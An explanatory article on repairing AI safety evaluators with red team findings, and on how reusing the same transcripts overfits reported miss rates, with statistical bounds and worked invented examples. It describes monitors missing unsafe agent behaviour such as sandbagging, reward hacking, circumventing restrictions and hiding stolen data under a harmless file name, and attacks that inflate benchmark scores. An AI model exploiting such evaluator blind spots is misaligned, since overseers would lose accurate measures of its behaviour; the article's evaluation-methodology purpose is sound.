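# Tuning AI evaluators on red team findings and the risk of overfitting the safety evaluation

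## What AI evaluators do and how red team findings change them

An AI evaluator is an AI system that decides whether a transcript, a record of what another AI system wrote and did, shows unsafe behaviour. The transcript might be a chat with a user or the list of commands an agent ran on a computer. Laboratories use evaluators to count how often a model lies, helps with a crime or works around a restriction, and they publish many of these counts when they release the model. Evaluators also make mistakes, so developers use red teams, which are people or programs that deliberately search for failures, to find them. Each case the evaluator judged wrongly is a red team finding, and developers use these findings to repair the evaluator. If they then test the repaired evaluator on the same cases, its error rate tends to be lower than it would be on new ones. Statisticians call this overfitting,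 because the repair fits those cases more closely than the wider range they came from.

Laboratories give this work to AI because there is too much for people to read. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes how METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, investigated a hack by a swarm of AI agents. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). METR's small team handed much of the analysis to other AI agents, spent roughly $400,000 on it, and warned in its report that those agents were often unreliable.

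### Judges, classifiers and monitors

What developers can change in an evaluator depends on how it is built. A prompted judge is a general-purpose language model that is given written instructions, usually with a rubric, and then a transcript, and returns a verdict or a grade. Developers can change it by rewriting a paragraph of the instructions. A trained classifier is a model whose numerical parameters developers have adjusted using labelled examples, and changing it usually requires more examples and more training. A monitor evaluates a system in use, either live or afterwards from stored traffic, and may contain judges and classifiers. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a monitor with several layers: probes on the model's internal activations, a model that reviews the agent's actions, an agent that investigates, and behind those an automated investigation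 and human responders.

Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic launched in October 2025 and later handed to the nonprofit Meridian Labs, uses a prompted judge. A researcher writes a seed instruction, a short plain-language description of a situation to try. An auditor model invents a user and setting, simulates any tools the scenario needs, and talks with the model under test for up to 30 turns by default. If the model under test pushes back, the auditor can rewind the conversation and try another approach. A judge model then grades the transcript. According to Meridian Labs' documentation, *Inspect Petri*, the current version has more than 170 built-in seeds and 38 judging dimensions, including unprompted sycophancy and awareness of being tested. The judge scores each dimension from 1 to 10 and gives a written reason that cites particular messages. Users can also write their own rubrics,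 so anyone who dislikes a verdict can rewrite the instructions that produced it. Such changes are ordinary maintenance, but they also create a risk of overfitting the evaluation.

When Anthropic released the first version of the tool, it called the evaluation "very provisional" and advised people to read the transcripts as well as the scores. Even so, Anthropic has used the tool on every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute made it a major part of its tests for models that might sabotage AI research.

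Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, describes evaluators of every form. A judge scored about 4,100 simulated sessions on several dozen dimensions. Classifiers screened training episodes for cheating and lying, though the term is used loosely, since one of the "classifiers" is Claude Opus 4.8, a general-purpose model. An offline monitor checked internal traffic and detected the model circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01 percent of completions. The rates from the classifiers and the monitor are safety scores, meaning rates of unsafe behaviour as an evaluator counted them, including its mistakes. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists similar methods, namely fixed test suites, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing.

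### Misses, false alarms and what a rate refers to

The miss rate is the share of unsafe transcripts that the evaluator passes as safe. The false alarm rate is the share of safe transcripts that it flags as unsafe. The technical literature also uses recall (also called sensitivity), which is one minus the miss rate, and specificity, which is one minus the false alarm rate. Measuring either error rate requires a reference answer, usually a human label, so the labellers' mistakes also affect the measured rates.

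Many evaluators return a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold at which a transcript counts as unsafe. A stricter threshold catches more unsafe transcripts but also raises more false alarms. Hall and Thompson measured this tradeoff on transcripts that METR's reviewers had labelled by hand. At a false alarm rate of 5 percent, the strongest AI evaluators caught nearly all the reward hacking (cheating on a task to get the score) and around 80 percent of the sandbagging (hiding an ability on purpose). Even at that rate, false alarms can outnumber true catches when the behaviour is rare. If 2 in 100 transcripts contained sandbagging, such an evaluator would raise about three false alarms for every true catch.

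Anthropic's system card describes classifiers set to err in opposite directions. The classifier for lying flags only clear-cut cases of a model misreporting its own work. This reduces false alarms but presumably misses more cases, so the 0.18 percent of episodes it flagged in one comparison is better read as a lower bound. The classifiers that block dangerous cybersecurity requests have a wide safety margin, so they also block some harmless uses.

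An error rate also has to be defined over a population, meaning the full range of cases it covers and how often each occurs. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter that treats red teaming as measurement, applies this to the success rates of attacks on AI models. Two such rates are comparable only if they involve comparable harmful goals, count attempts and define success in the same way, and rely on a judge that errs equally often on both. The last condition can fail unnoticed, because one model's writing style may set off more false alarms than another's. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) explains that the absolute values of Petri's scores depend on how many of the seeds could bring out a given behaviour at all, and that this number is largely arbitrary. The scores are therefore good for comparing models but poor for estimating how often a behaviour occurs in the world.

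A miss rate measured on red team transcripts likewise applies to the kind of transcript this red team produces, which may be harder or easier to judge than transcripts of users' conversations. It also measures only the evaluator's misses, so it doesn't count harmful behaviours that no scenario provoked.

### The repair loop

To repair an evaluator, developers usually start with transcripts produced by the red team. The evaluator judges them, and people check its verdicts. Developers read the misses, group them by apparent cause, and change the evaluator. They then run it again on the same transcripts. If the miss rate is still too high, they make further changes and run it again. When the rate is low enough, they report it.

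Google's how-to guide *Build an expert judge*, from Chrome for Developers, teaches nearly this procedure to developers building judges for their apps' output. Experts label 30 to 50 samples. The developer runs the judge on them, groups the failures, reads the judge's stated reasons and revises the instructions and rubric "until the metrics hit your targets". For toxic output, the target is to catch everything. This is reasonable, since the failures are the best available guide to what needs fixing.

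The guide then adds a final test on 15 to 20 fresh samples. Testing on fresh samples is the right idea, but 15 to 20 is too few. If ten of them are bad, a judge that misses 15 percent of bad output will still catch all ten about one time in five. The guide also recommends resampling the original data to prove that high scores are not luck. Resampling shows how much a score would vary with a different draw of cases, but not how much of the score comes from having tuned the judge on those same cases.

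Developers can respond to a red team finding by editing the evaluator's prompt, typically to add a rule or a clarification. They can also add the missed cases as examples, either in the prompt or in a classifier's training data, or move the threshold. An edit may affect verdicts well beyond the case that prompted it. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, found that a judge can flag a response when it checks one rule alone but pass the same response when that rule is part of a longer list. For example, Claude Haiku 5.5 treated a reply that encouraged giving melatonin to a ten-year-old as forbidden medical advice under the single rule, but found no violation under the full rulebook. In every model tested, the inconsistency grew with the number of rules, and the error was almost always towards leniency. A developer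 who adds a rule for each finding could therefore fix the known misses but create others, and rerunning the old failures might not reveal the new ones.

Adding examples is no guarantee either. Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, trained a classifier with about 6,000 adversarial examples to recognise descriptions of injury. *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* reports that the models were too small to learn even the examples they had. After the paper came out, a researcher wrote descriptions of blatant injuries that the classifier missed. This was underfitting, the opposite of overfitting, and it is much less likely with a large modern model.

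OpenAI uses recorded incidents, simulated attacks and red-teaming to evaluate and improve its monitor. The same cases cannot safely serve both purposes, so developers usually divide them by use. A development set holds cases that developers read and use to change the evaluator. Developers don't see the cases in a validation set, but they repeatedly see scores on it and use those scores to choose between versions. They keep a final test set out of all tuning and use it once, on a frozen version. A set's type can change with how developers use it. For example, the fresh samples in the Google guide are a final test set when the judge is first tested on them, but they become a validation set if the judge fails and the developer revises it and tests it on them again.

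### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, a laboratory's red team collects 400 harmful transcripts, and the first version of the laboratory's evaluator misses 80 of them, or 20 percent. The developers read the misses, edit the evaluator and run it on all 400 again. After ten rounds it misses 8, and the laboratory records a miss rate of 2 percent. The same red team then uses the same methods to produce 400 more harmful transcripts, which no developer has seen. The evaluator misses 60 of these, or 15 percent.

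The overfitting gap is the miss rate on fresh cases from the same source minus the miss rate on the cases used for tuning. Here it is 13 percentage points. The gap arose because ten rounds of editing kept whatever worked on the 400 transcripts used for tuning. Bad luck in the second draw cannot explain it, because 60 misses in 400 are compatible with a true rate of roughly 12 to 19 percent, well above the 2 percent on the tuning cases. A change in the population cannot explain it either, because the invented red team did not change its methods.

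The repair probably helped. Version 1 missed 20 percent of transcripts it had not been tuned on, and the final version misses 15 percent of such transcripts, so the laboratory seems to have gained 5 percentage points rather than the 18 it believes it gained. With 400 cases on each side, the true improvement could be anywhere from nothing to about 10 points.

### From the miss rate to the safety score

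Suppose the invented laboratory now runs this evaluator over a new model's transcripts to find out how often the model behaves unsafely. Write p for the true rate of unsafe behaviour. Then

flagged share = p × (1 − miss rate) + (1 − p) × (false alarm rate)

Suppose 2 percent of transcripts are unsafe (p = 0.02), the evaluator flags 1 percent of safe transcripts by mistake, and it misses 15 percent of unsafe ones, as it did on fresh cases. It then flags 0.02 × 0.85 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0268, or 2.68 percent of all transcripts. The first term is the unsafe transcripts it catches, and the second is the safe ones it flags by mistake.

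The laboratory sees the 2.68 and wants p, so it solves the equation the other way round:

p = (flagged share − false alarm rate) / (1 − miss rate − false alarm rate)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits this correction to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978. It was first used for screening tests. With the correct miss rate, it gives 0.0168 / 0.84, or 2 percent. With the believed miss rate of 2 percent, it gives 0.0168 / 0.97, or 1.73 percent, which is slightly too low but close enough for many purposes.

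The evaluator passes 15 percent of the unsafe transcripts. These make up 0.3 percent of all transcripts, which is 7.5 times the 0.04 percent that would pass if the evaluator missed 2 percent of the unsafe ones.

| Per million transcripts, 2% of them unsafe (invented) | If the miss rate were 2% | At the fresh-case miss rate of 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe and caught | 19,600 | 17,000 |
| Unsafe and passed as safe | 400 | 3,000 |
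| Safe but flagged | 9,800 | 9,800 |
| All flagged | 29,400 | 26,800 |

The two errors differ so much in size because the estimate of p depends on the share of unsafe transcripts caught, where 85 percent is fairly close to 98 percent, while the leak depends on the share missed, where 15 percent is 7.5 times 2 percent. A laboratory that also used its own estimate of 1.73 percent for p would expect a leak of about 0.035 percent and be wrong by a factor of nearly nine. Hall and Thompson draw a similar distinction from their labelled transcripts. They find AI auditors extremely useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is, but do not think them feasible where it is very important to catch nearly every case.

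The raw flagged share does not reveal this. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that an imperfect judge overstates a rate when the true rate is low and understates it when the true rate is high. The switch happens where the true rate equals the false alarm rate divided by the sum of the two error rates, which in the invented example is 1/16, or 6.25 percent. The laboratory's true rate of 2 percent is well below that, so its flagged share of 2.68 percent looks like a cautious overestimate even though the evaluator misses 3,000 harmful transcripts per million evaluated.

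The estimate of p is also less reliable when the miss rate is high. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge that caught only about a fifth of the defects in a production system of transaction agents. The judge flagged nothing in one set of conversations, but a flagged share near zero from such a judge reveals almost nothing about the true rate. If it had flagged one in ten, the correction would have put the true share of defects between 29 and 56 percent, and even that range is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

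These calculations need the judge's error rates, which Lee and colleagues estimate from a calibration set of cases that both humans and the judge have labelled. Their confidence intervals widen when the set is small. The derivation assumes that the judge is fixed and that the calibration set is a sample collected to measure it. If the invented laboratory used its original 400 transcripts, it would enter the 2 percent miss rate and get a confidence interval around the wrong estimate. It could use the fresh 400 instead, but its developers will want to read the 60 misses and fix them. The 15 percent would then describe an earlier version of the evaluator, and a new score on the same transcripts would be unreliable because the evaluator had been tuned on them. Collecting fresh harmful transcripts takes money and expert time, so no laboratory can do it after every edit. Developers therefore need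 to know when a miss rate measured after tuning is still informative.

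## Why reusing the same cases biases the measured error rate

A laboratory already knows that its 400 red team transcripts are harmful, so it gains little from learning how the evaluator judges those particular ones. The miss rate on them matters because it estimates the miss rate in the population they came from. The argument that tuning spoils this estimate has four steps:

1. The miss rate on a set of cases estimates the miss rate in the population.
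2. The usual guarantee that the estimate is close applies to an evaluator that somebody chose without using those cases.
3. Tuning on the cases makes the evaluator depend on them.
4. The guarantee therefore lapses, and since developers keep the changes that lower the measured rate, that rate tends to be too low.

### What the argument needs

The first step requires correctly labeled cases that resemble a random sample from the population. Red teams rarely produce such a sample, because when an idea succeeds they try variations on it, which creates groups of similar transcripts. Suppose the 400 invented transcripts came from 40 ideas, ten from each, and that verdicts on transcripts from the same idea had a correlation of 0.5. The estimate of the miss rate would then be only about as precise as one from 73 unrelated transcripts. A set made up entirely of red team findings is worse, because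 by definition the first version of the evaluator missed every case in it. Its miss rate on that set is therefore 100 percent, whatever it is in the population. The invented laboratory avoided this by keeping the 320 harmful transcripts that the first version caught.

The second step depends on what the evaluator's builders knew. *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, states the general condition that a confidence interval is valid only if the analyst chose the analysis without examining the data. This condition doesn't depend on how good the evaluator is. It applies to each version separately, so the invented laboratory's 15 percent holds for the final version but not for any later one.

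Tuning has made an evaluator depend on the cases if a different draw of 400 would have led to a different evaluator. Usually it would, since the developers would have read other misses and written other rules. But the dependence can be slight. If the evaluator was missing harm because it cut off long transcripts halfway, almost any draw would have exposed the bug and led to the same fix, so the error rate measured afterwards would be nearly right. *How much does your data exploration overfit?* (2015) quantifies this dependence using mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. There is no bias if the choice of what to report is independent of the noise in the estimates, and the more the choice depends on the noise, the larger the bias can be.

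When developers reuse the same cases, the measured miss rate tends to be too low because of how they choose between versions. The loss of the guarantee would not cause this by itself. Each version's measured rate differs from its true rate by chance, depending on which cases happened to be in the set. A developer who keeps the version with the lowest measured rate favours versions that are truly better, but also versions that were lucky, and the luck does not carry over to new cases. A developer who ignored the scores and kept the cheapest version would introduce no bias. The measured rate of a version chosen by its score is therefore likely to be too low, but this reasoning does not establish by how much.

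### Evaluators fixed in advance

Start with one evaluator that nobody tuned on the cases, and n harmful transcripts drawn independently from the population. Hoeffding's bound, a standard result about averages, limits the chance that the measured miss rate is off by more than some amount ε:

P(|measured rate − true rate| > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2ε²n)

With 400 transcripts, the chance of an error above 6.8 percentage points is at most 5 percent. This bound is conservative because it holds for every possible true rate. If an evaluator's true miss rate is 10 percent, the measured rate will fall within about 3 points of that 95 percent of the time. In both cases, the error shrinks with the square root of the number of transcripts, so halving it takes four times as many.

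Now suppose there are k evaluators, and that developers wrote all of them before running any. The chance that at least one measured rate is far off cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances. This is the union bound, and Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, a paper on leaderboards for machine learning competitions, use it to describe the case without adaptive choice:

P(some measured rate is off by more than ε) ≤ 2k exp(−2ε²n)

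Setting the right-hand side to 5 percent gives ε = √(ln(40k) / 2n), which grows roughly as √(log k / n). Because of the logarithm, the allowed error grows slowly as evaluators are added. On 400 transcripts, it is 9.1 percentage points for 20 evaluators and 14.8 for a million.

The prompt with the lowest measured miss rate will still look better than it is. If 20 judge prompts each have a true miss rate of 10 percent and their errors are independent, each should miss about 40 of 400 harmful transcripts, give or take 6. The best of the 20 will miss about 29, or 7.2 percent. It is no better than the other 19, so a laboratory that picks it and reports 7.2 percent understates the miss rate by 2.8 points. With 1,000 such prompts, the best would have a measured miss rate of a little over 5 percent.

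The understatement is larger when the prompts' errors are independent. Prompts for the same judge mostly miss the same transcripts, so their measured error rates differ less by chance. If the errors of any two prompts had a correlation of 0.75, the understatement would halve, to 1.4 points.

This is the ordinary problem of multiple testing. The laboratory knows that it tried 20 prompts, so it can widen its interval to cover all 20, or test the winning prompt once on new cases. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues call the correction easy when the full list of candidates is known and independent of the test cases, but the repair loop produces no such list.

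### Evaluators that depend on earlier scores

In the repair loop, developers write each new version after seeing how the previous one scored. If they went through ten versions, k in the union bound has to count more than those ten. The bound applies only to a list that was complete before anyone saw a score, so the list must also include the versions the developers would have written if the scores had come out differently. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken call this the garden of forking paths.

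If the developers learn only scores, we can count the possible versions of the evaluator. When each score is just "pass" or "fail", there is one possible first version, two possible second versions, four possible third versions, and so on, for a total of 1,023 over ten rounds. If the developers see the exact number of misses out of 400, each score can take 401 values, and there are more than 10²³ possible tenth versions alone. Dwork and colleagues use the same counting argument to show that if b bits are enough to write down all the earlier answers, the chance of a bad estimate grows by a factor of at most 2ᵇ.

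| Ten versions tested on 400 transcripts | Versions the union bound must cover | Error allowed at 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All written in advance | 10 | 8.7 points |
| Developers hear pass or fail | 1,023 | 11.5 points |
| Developers see the exact miss count | about 3 × 10²³ | 27 points |

An allowance of 27 points is useless for an evaluator that misses 15 percent. The allowance is only an upper limit and does not show that errors of that kind happen. Blum and Hardt describe an attack that produces them in a setting like that of Kaggle, which hosts machine learning competitions. The organiser holds hidden labels, and entrants submit guesses and see only a score.

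A contest entrant who knows nothing about the problem submits 100 classifiers, each of which labels the same 1,000 cases by coin flips. Each gets about half of them right, give or take 1.6 points. The entrant then reverses all the answers of any classifier that scored below half, so every classifier is now right on at least half of the cases, and the average is 51.3 percent. The extra 1.3 points are luck, but because all 100 classifiers were lucky on the same cases, the entrant can combine their small advantages by taking a majority vote on each case. Out of 100 votes, about 51.3 are correct on average, with a standard deviation of 5, so the majority is right on about 60 percent of the cases. On fresh cases, the majority is right only half the time, because the votes are still coin flips.

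In the published version, the entrant discards the classifiers that scored below half, and with these numbers the vote would reach about 57 percent. Blum and Hardt prove that the advantage over guessing is of order √(k / n). In the variant with reversed answers, it is close to √(k / n) divided by π while k is much smaller than n. The best single classifier out of the 100 would show about 54 percent. With 400 classifiers, the best one would show about 55 percent and the vote with reversed answers about 69 percent.

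They also simulated the attack on 4,000 hidden labels, with another 8,000 kept aside. The vote's score improved steadily on the 4,000 as submissions accumulated, but was no better than chance on the 8,000. Kaggle's rounding of scores to five decimal places did not prevent the attack, which works as long as scores are accurate to within 1/√n, where n is the number of hidden labels, or 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 labels.

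Reusing cases can bias a measured miss rate in the same way. Suppose all 1,000 cases are harmful transcripts, and each classifier flags a random half of all possible transcripts, safe or harmful. After the same reversals and the same vote, the measured miss rate would be about 40 percent, but the vote would miss 50 percent of new harmful transcripts and wrongly flag half the safe ones.

Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, point out that this takes little adaptivity, since the entrant can choose all the random classifiers in advance and only the final vote depends on their scores. They also note that the vote resembles common ways of combining models. A laboratory could do nearly the same thing by accident if it wrote 100 judge prompts, scored them all on one set, kept those that did well and took a majority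 verdict. Most of the measured performance would reflect the prompts' real skill, but the part due to luck would accumulate as it does with random classifiers.

The same paper shows that this kind of overfitting is harder when there are more possible answers. With m possible answers, an attacker needs at least on the order of m times as many submissions to produce the same bias, so an evaluator that answers only "safe" or "unsafe" gets the least protection.

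### What the general theorems prove

*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) examines how many adaptively chosen questions an analyst can answer correctly from one sample. The questions are statistical queries, which ask for the average of some function over the population, such as a miss rate. If the analyst takes the sample average as the answer, as developers do when they rerun an evaluator on the same cases, the sample may have to grow in proportion to the number of questions, which is no better than collecting fresh cases for each one.

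They then proved that altering the answers can allow many more adaptive questions. Adding a suitable amount of random noise to each answer allows roughly n² questions from n cases. A more elaborate method, which coordinates the answers, allows a number exponential in n, but its running time is exponential in the dimension of the data (roughly, how many yes-or-no attributes describe a case), which makes it too slow for long transcripts.

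Both methods rely on differential privacy, a property invented to protect people whose records are in a database. An algorithm is differentially private if changing any one record barely changes the probability of any output. Dwork and colleagues proved that if an analyst learns about a sample only through such an algorithm, the answer to any question the analyst then asks will have nearly the same average on the sample as in the population. This is because the analyst can overfit only by learning something peculiar to the cases in the sample, and the noise the algorithm adds hides what is peculiar to any one of them. Thresholdout and the Ladder, two methods for reusing hidden test sets, came out of this line of work.

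Others proved that these results leave little room for improvement. *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) showed that no computationally efficient method can guarantee accurate answers to more than about n³ adaptive questions. Its proof constructs an analyst who defeats any such method. The analyst asks roughly n² carefully designed questions, and the answers identify one case in the sample. The analyst leaves that case out of later questions and repeats the procedure until nearly the whole sample is identified. The analyst can then easily ask a question on which the sample gives a badly wrong answer. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) used a more efficient design to lower the limit to about n², which matches what added noise can achieve.

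The analyst in these proofs is a strange one. It knows the population in advance and lacks only the sample. It also encrypts its questions, so that whoever answers them cannot tell what they ask about cases outside the sample. The proofs therefore assume that secure encryption exists, and that the data have many dimensions. (With even more dimensions, Steinke and Ullman need no assumption about encryption.)

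Somebody who already knew the population would have no reason to estimate a miss rate. *Adaptive Data Analysis in a Balanced Adversarial Model* (Nissim, Stemmer and Tsfadia, 2023) addresses this objection with a proof in which one party chooses the population and another, who knows nothing about it, asks the questions. The limit of about n² questions still holds, but the proof needs the stronger assumption that public-key cryptography is possible. The worst case can therefore occur even when the questioner doesn't know the population, though it still takes a deliberate and elaborate attack.

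For 400 transcripts, n² is 160,000. The theorems establish only how the limit grows, so 160,000 is not an exact threshold, but ten rounds of editing are clearly far below it. The hardness results are therefore of almost no use for predicting how much ordinary tuning overfits. The √(k / n) attack is more relevant because it needs only hundreds of scores, but it too involves someone who sets out to exploit luck. Developers want an evaluator that works, and most of their edits are attempts at a real improvement. Evidence from competitions suggests that overfitting is usually much milder than in the worst case. Still, the worst case shows that counting versions cannot guarantee that a reused score is accurate. A laboratory also needs either a limit on what the scores reveal or a reason to think its own developers exploit luck less than the attacker does.

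One such reason is that people mostly react to clear new records, which are rare and so reveal little. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows that this protection weakens when there are many ways to be best, as in a benchmark that scores each model on several criteria and lets users weight them as they like. For any fixed number of criteria, the test set needs to grow only with log k. Once the number of criteria reaches a modest multiple of log k, the test set has to grow with √k, as it does for arbitrary adaptive questions.

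They also ran attacks on four benchmarks for language models. Each submission was a random rule for sending prompts to one of two models, and a final rule combined earlier ones by majority vote. When the attacker saw per-task scores for every submission that no earlier one had dominated, the final rule ranked first on the reused cases but not on held-out ones in 95 percent of trials, averaged over the four benchmarks. When the attacker saw only an overall score, and only when it set a new record, this happened in about 49 percent of trials. The attacks took thousands of submissions, and Allouah and Duchi do not establish how often this problem arises in ordinary development. But safety evaluators tend to produce many scores. Petri's judge rates 38 dimensions, and a team repairing an evaluator will want a miss rate for each kind of harm.

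### Seeing scores and reading transcripts

These theorems all bound what developers can learn from answers about hidden cases. They don't cover the hypothetical developers, who read the transcripts of the cases the evaluator missed.

Reading the missed transcripts once can bias the measured error rate more than seeing any number of scores, because transcripts contain details that scores don't. Suppose an evaluator stores the text of the 80 transcripts that version 1 missed and flags any transcript identical to one of them. After one round, its miss rate on the 400 transcripts is zero, but it still misses 20 percent of fresh transcripts, as version 1 did. No developer would build this on purpose, but a narrow rule can have much the same effect. If an agent in one transcript hid stolen data in a file called "holiday photos", a developer who read it might tell the evaluator to be suspicious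 of files with harmless names and give that one as the example. The rule will catch the known case and may catch very few others.

In the invented example, the final version had a measured error rate of 2 percent on the tuning cases, but its true rate is probably between 12 and 19 percent. If the developers had written all ten versions in advance, the chance that any version with a true rate of 12 percent or more would measure as low as 2 percent would have been under 1 percent. Choosing the version with the lowest measured rate from a fixed list therefore cannot plausibly explain the gap, but writing rules around particular transcripts can.

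Cases that developers have read and used are therefore training data, even if no one runs a training algorithm on them. Thresholdout and similar methods cannot turn them back into test data. The proof by Dwork and colleagues holds however the analyst reasons, but only if all the analyst's information about the sample comes through the protected algorithm. Adding noise to later scores doesn't remove what someone has already learned from reading a transcript. The same is true if an AI agent does the tuning and can open the folder where the cases are stored.

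*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) supports drawing the line here with experiments on AI agents that do data science. The agents could submit one model after another, each informed by earlier results, but they learned about the validation data only through yes-or-no answers, and they overfitted little. With access to the validation data itself, the same agents could be steered into overfitting. The proposed explanation, which is close to the counting argument above, is that a final model has little room to fit the quirks of the validation data if it depends on that data only through a short message.

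Hiding the transcripts makes an evaluator harder to improve. *RoboPhD* (2026) describes two automatic optimisers, GEPA and Autoresearch, which improve AI agents by repeated revision. When they test a candidate on validation cases, they receive only the average score, without a case-by-case diagnosis, to avoid overfitting. These tests help to rank candidates but don't show how to improve the next one. With a limit of 1,500 tests, GEPA could try only about 7 candidates if it used 200 validation cases, and about 13 if it used 100. The smaller set led to better final results in all eight comparisons, though it ranks candidates less reliably. Safety teams face the same trade-off each time they decide whether to read a new batch of failures.

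Feedback on hidden cases can range from a bare score to a full transcript. A colleague who reads the misses and reports that "most of them are in Spanish" reveals more than a score would. Sharing that pattern may well be worthwhile, since it is likely to hold in the population too, but the next score on those cases will be less trustworthy.

Reading cases and writing rules from them has much the same effect as contamination, which occurs when test cases, or close copies, enter a model's training data. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) separates contamination from adaptive overfitting, in which repeated evaluation leaks information about a benchmark into development decisions. A contaminated score can be wrong the first time the test is run. If the model behind a judge had trained on published red team transcripts, it might recognise them without being any better at judging new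 ones. Keeping the cases private guards against contamination but not against adaptive reuse, which, as Allouah and Duchi point out, persists when the test set is hidden and no test example has reached the training data. A laboratory could keep all its test transcripts private and still report a miss rate that is too low, because its developers chose each version of the judge by its score on those transcripts.

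## How thresholds, prompts and examples absorb known failures

How closely an evaluator can fit 400 particular transcripts depends on which part developers adjust. A threshold is a single number, while a prompt may run to hundreds of words, any of which can refer to something in one transcript. A worked example pasted into the prompt is itself a transcript. The counting argument for a list of versions can also cover every setting of one part, but the limit it puts on overfitting is much looser for some parts than for others.

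### Thresholds

Suppose an evaluator gives every transcript a score for how suspicious it looks, and its developers finished building it before they saw the 400 harmful transcripts. They then use those transcripts to choose the score at which the evaluator raises a flag. The miss rate at any threshold is the share of harmful transcripts that score below it, so a graph of the miss rate against the threshold is the cumulative distribution of the scores. The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality, a result from 1956 that Pascal Massart sharpened in 1990, limits how far the measured graph can be from the true one anywhere along its length:

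P(error at some threshold > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2ε²n)

The right-hand side is the same as in Hoeffding's bound for a single evaluator. So with 400 transcripts and 95 percent confidence, the measured miss rate is within 6.8 percentage points of the true one at every threshold at once, and developers can try thousands of thresholds without weakening the guarantee. They have little room to overfit because lowering the threshold to catch one missed transcript also flags every transcript that scores higher, including safe ones.

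Lowering the threshold alone could not have produced the gap in the invented example. If the developers had only lowered it until the evaluator missed 8 of the 400, the true miss rate would be below 9 percent by the inequality, and between about 1 and 4 percent by a more exact calculation for thresholds set this way. The miss rate on the fresh transcripts was 15 percent. Lowering the threshold would have caused extra false alarms, but the laboratory's 2 percent estimate would have been roughly right.

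An error of 6.8 points matters more when the rate itself is tiny. Developers often choose a threshold to keep false alarms rare and then accept the resulting miss rate. With 400 safe transcripts and a target of 1 percent, they would set the threshold at the fourth-highest score. Its position then depends on four unusual transcripts, and the other 396 affect it only by scoring lower. The true false alarm rate at that threshold could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 2.2 percent. In the invented million transcripts, of which 980,000 are safe, that means between about 2,600 and 21,500 false alarms. Four hundred safe transcripts are too few for a target of 1 in 1,000, because even a threshold above all their scores could have a true false alarm rate of 0.7 percent. Collecting more harmful transcripts doesn't reduce this uncertainty, which comes from the safe ones.

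The guarantee also requires a single threshold and scores that don't depend on the cases. If developers set a separate threshold for each of the 38 dimensions that Petri's judge rates, with ten possible values for each, there are 10³⁸ combinations, and the union bound over them allows an error of 34 percentage points on 400 transcripts. If developers have also rewritten the judge's prompt after reading the transcripts, the inequality no longer applies.

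### The wording of a prompt

A union bound can cover prompts too. If developers may write up to B tokens, each from a vocabulary of V, there are at most V^(B+1) prompts they could write. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* gives the resulting limit, which holds for all of these prompts at once except with probability d:

error ≤ √(((B + 1) ln V + ln(2/d)) / 2n)

Unlike counting the scores that developers have seen, this holds however they arrived at the prompt, even if they read every transcript, because it already covers every prompt they might have written. It requires only that they set the length limit and chose the underlying model without using the cases. Instructions written beforehand don't count towards B.

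The disadvantage is the size of the bound. With 200 free tokens (around 150 English words), a vocabulary of 100,000, 400 cases and 95 percent confidence, the first term is 201 × 11.51, or about 2,314, and the second is 3.7. Dividing their sum by 800 and taking the square root gives 1.70, or 170 percentage points. No error rate can be wrong by more than 100 points, so the bound guarantees nothing. It drops below 100 points only for edits of 68 tokens or fewer, and bringing it down to 10 points for 200 tokens would take about 116,000 harmful transcripts.

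Most of those prompts are gibberish that no developer would write, yet the formula gives a random string the same penalty as a sensible instruction. *What Fits* suggests basing the penalty on probability instead. Before anyone looks at the cases, a language model assigns a probability to every possible prompt. A prompt with probability p then gets a penalty of −ln p instead of (B + 1) ln V, so the penalty grows as the wording becomes more unusual. Bounds of this kind are called PAC-Bayes bounds. They fit the intuition about narrow rules quite well, since a rule that mentions a file called "holiday photos" contains words that nobody would predict from the task alone.

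Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, tried this on a task close to safety evaluation. They used Gemini 2.0 Flash to decide whether online comments contained hate speech, and an automatic optimiser rewrote the prompt over 200 steps. The optimiser minimised the error on the tuning comments in some runs and the bound in others. They also varied the text on which the language model based its probabilities. One version was a short description of the task, and another was a longer text fitted to prompts from an earlier run.

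| How the prompt was chosen | Error on tuning comments | Error on test comments | Upper bound (90% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand, task description | 17.5% | 14.5% | over 100% |
| Tuned for accuracy, task description | 8.7% | 14.1% | over 100% |
| Tuned for the bound, task description | 13.1% | 11.2% | 46.8% |
| Tuned for the bound, fitted text | 13.3% | 10.4% | 69.5% |

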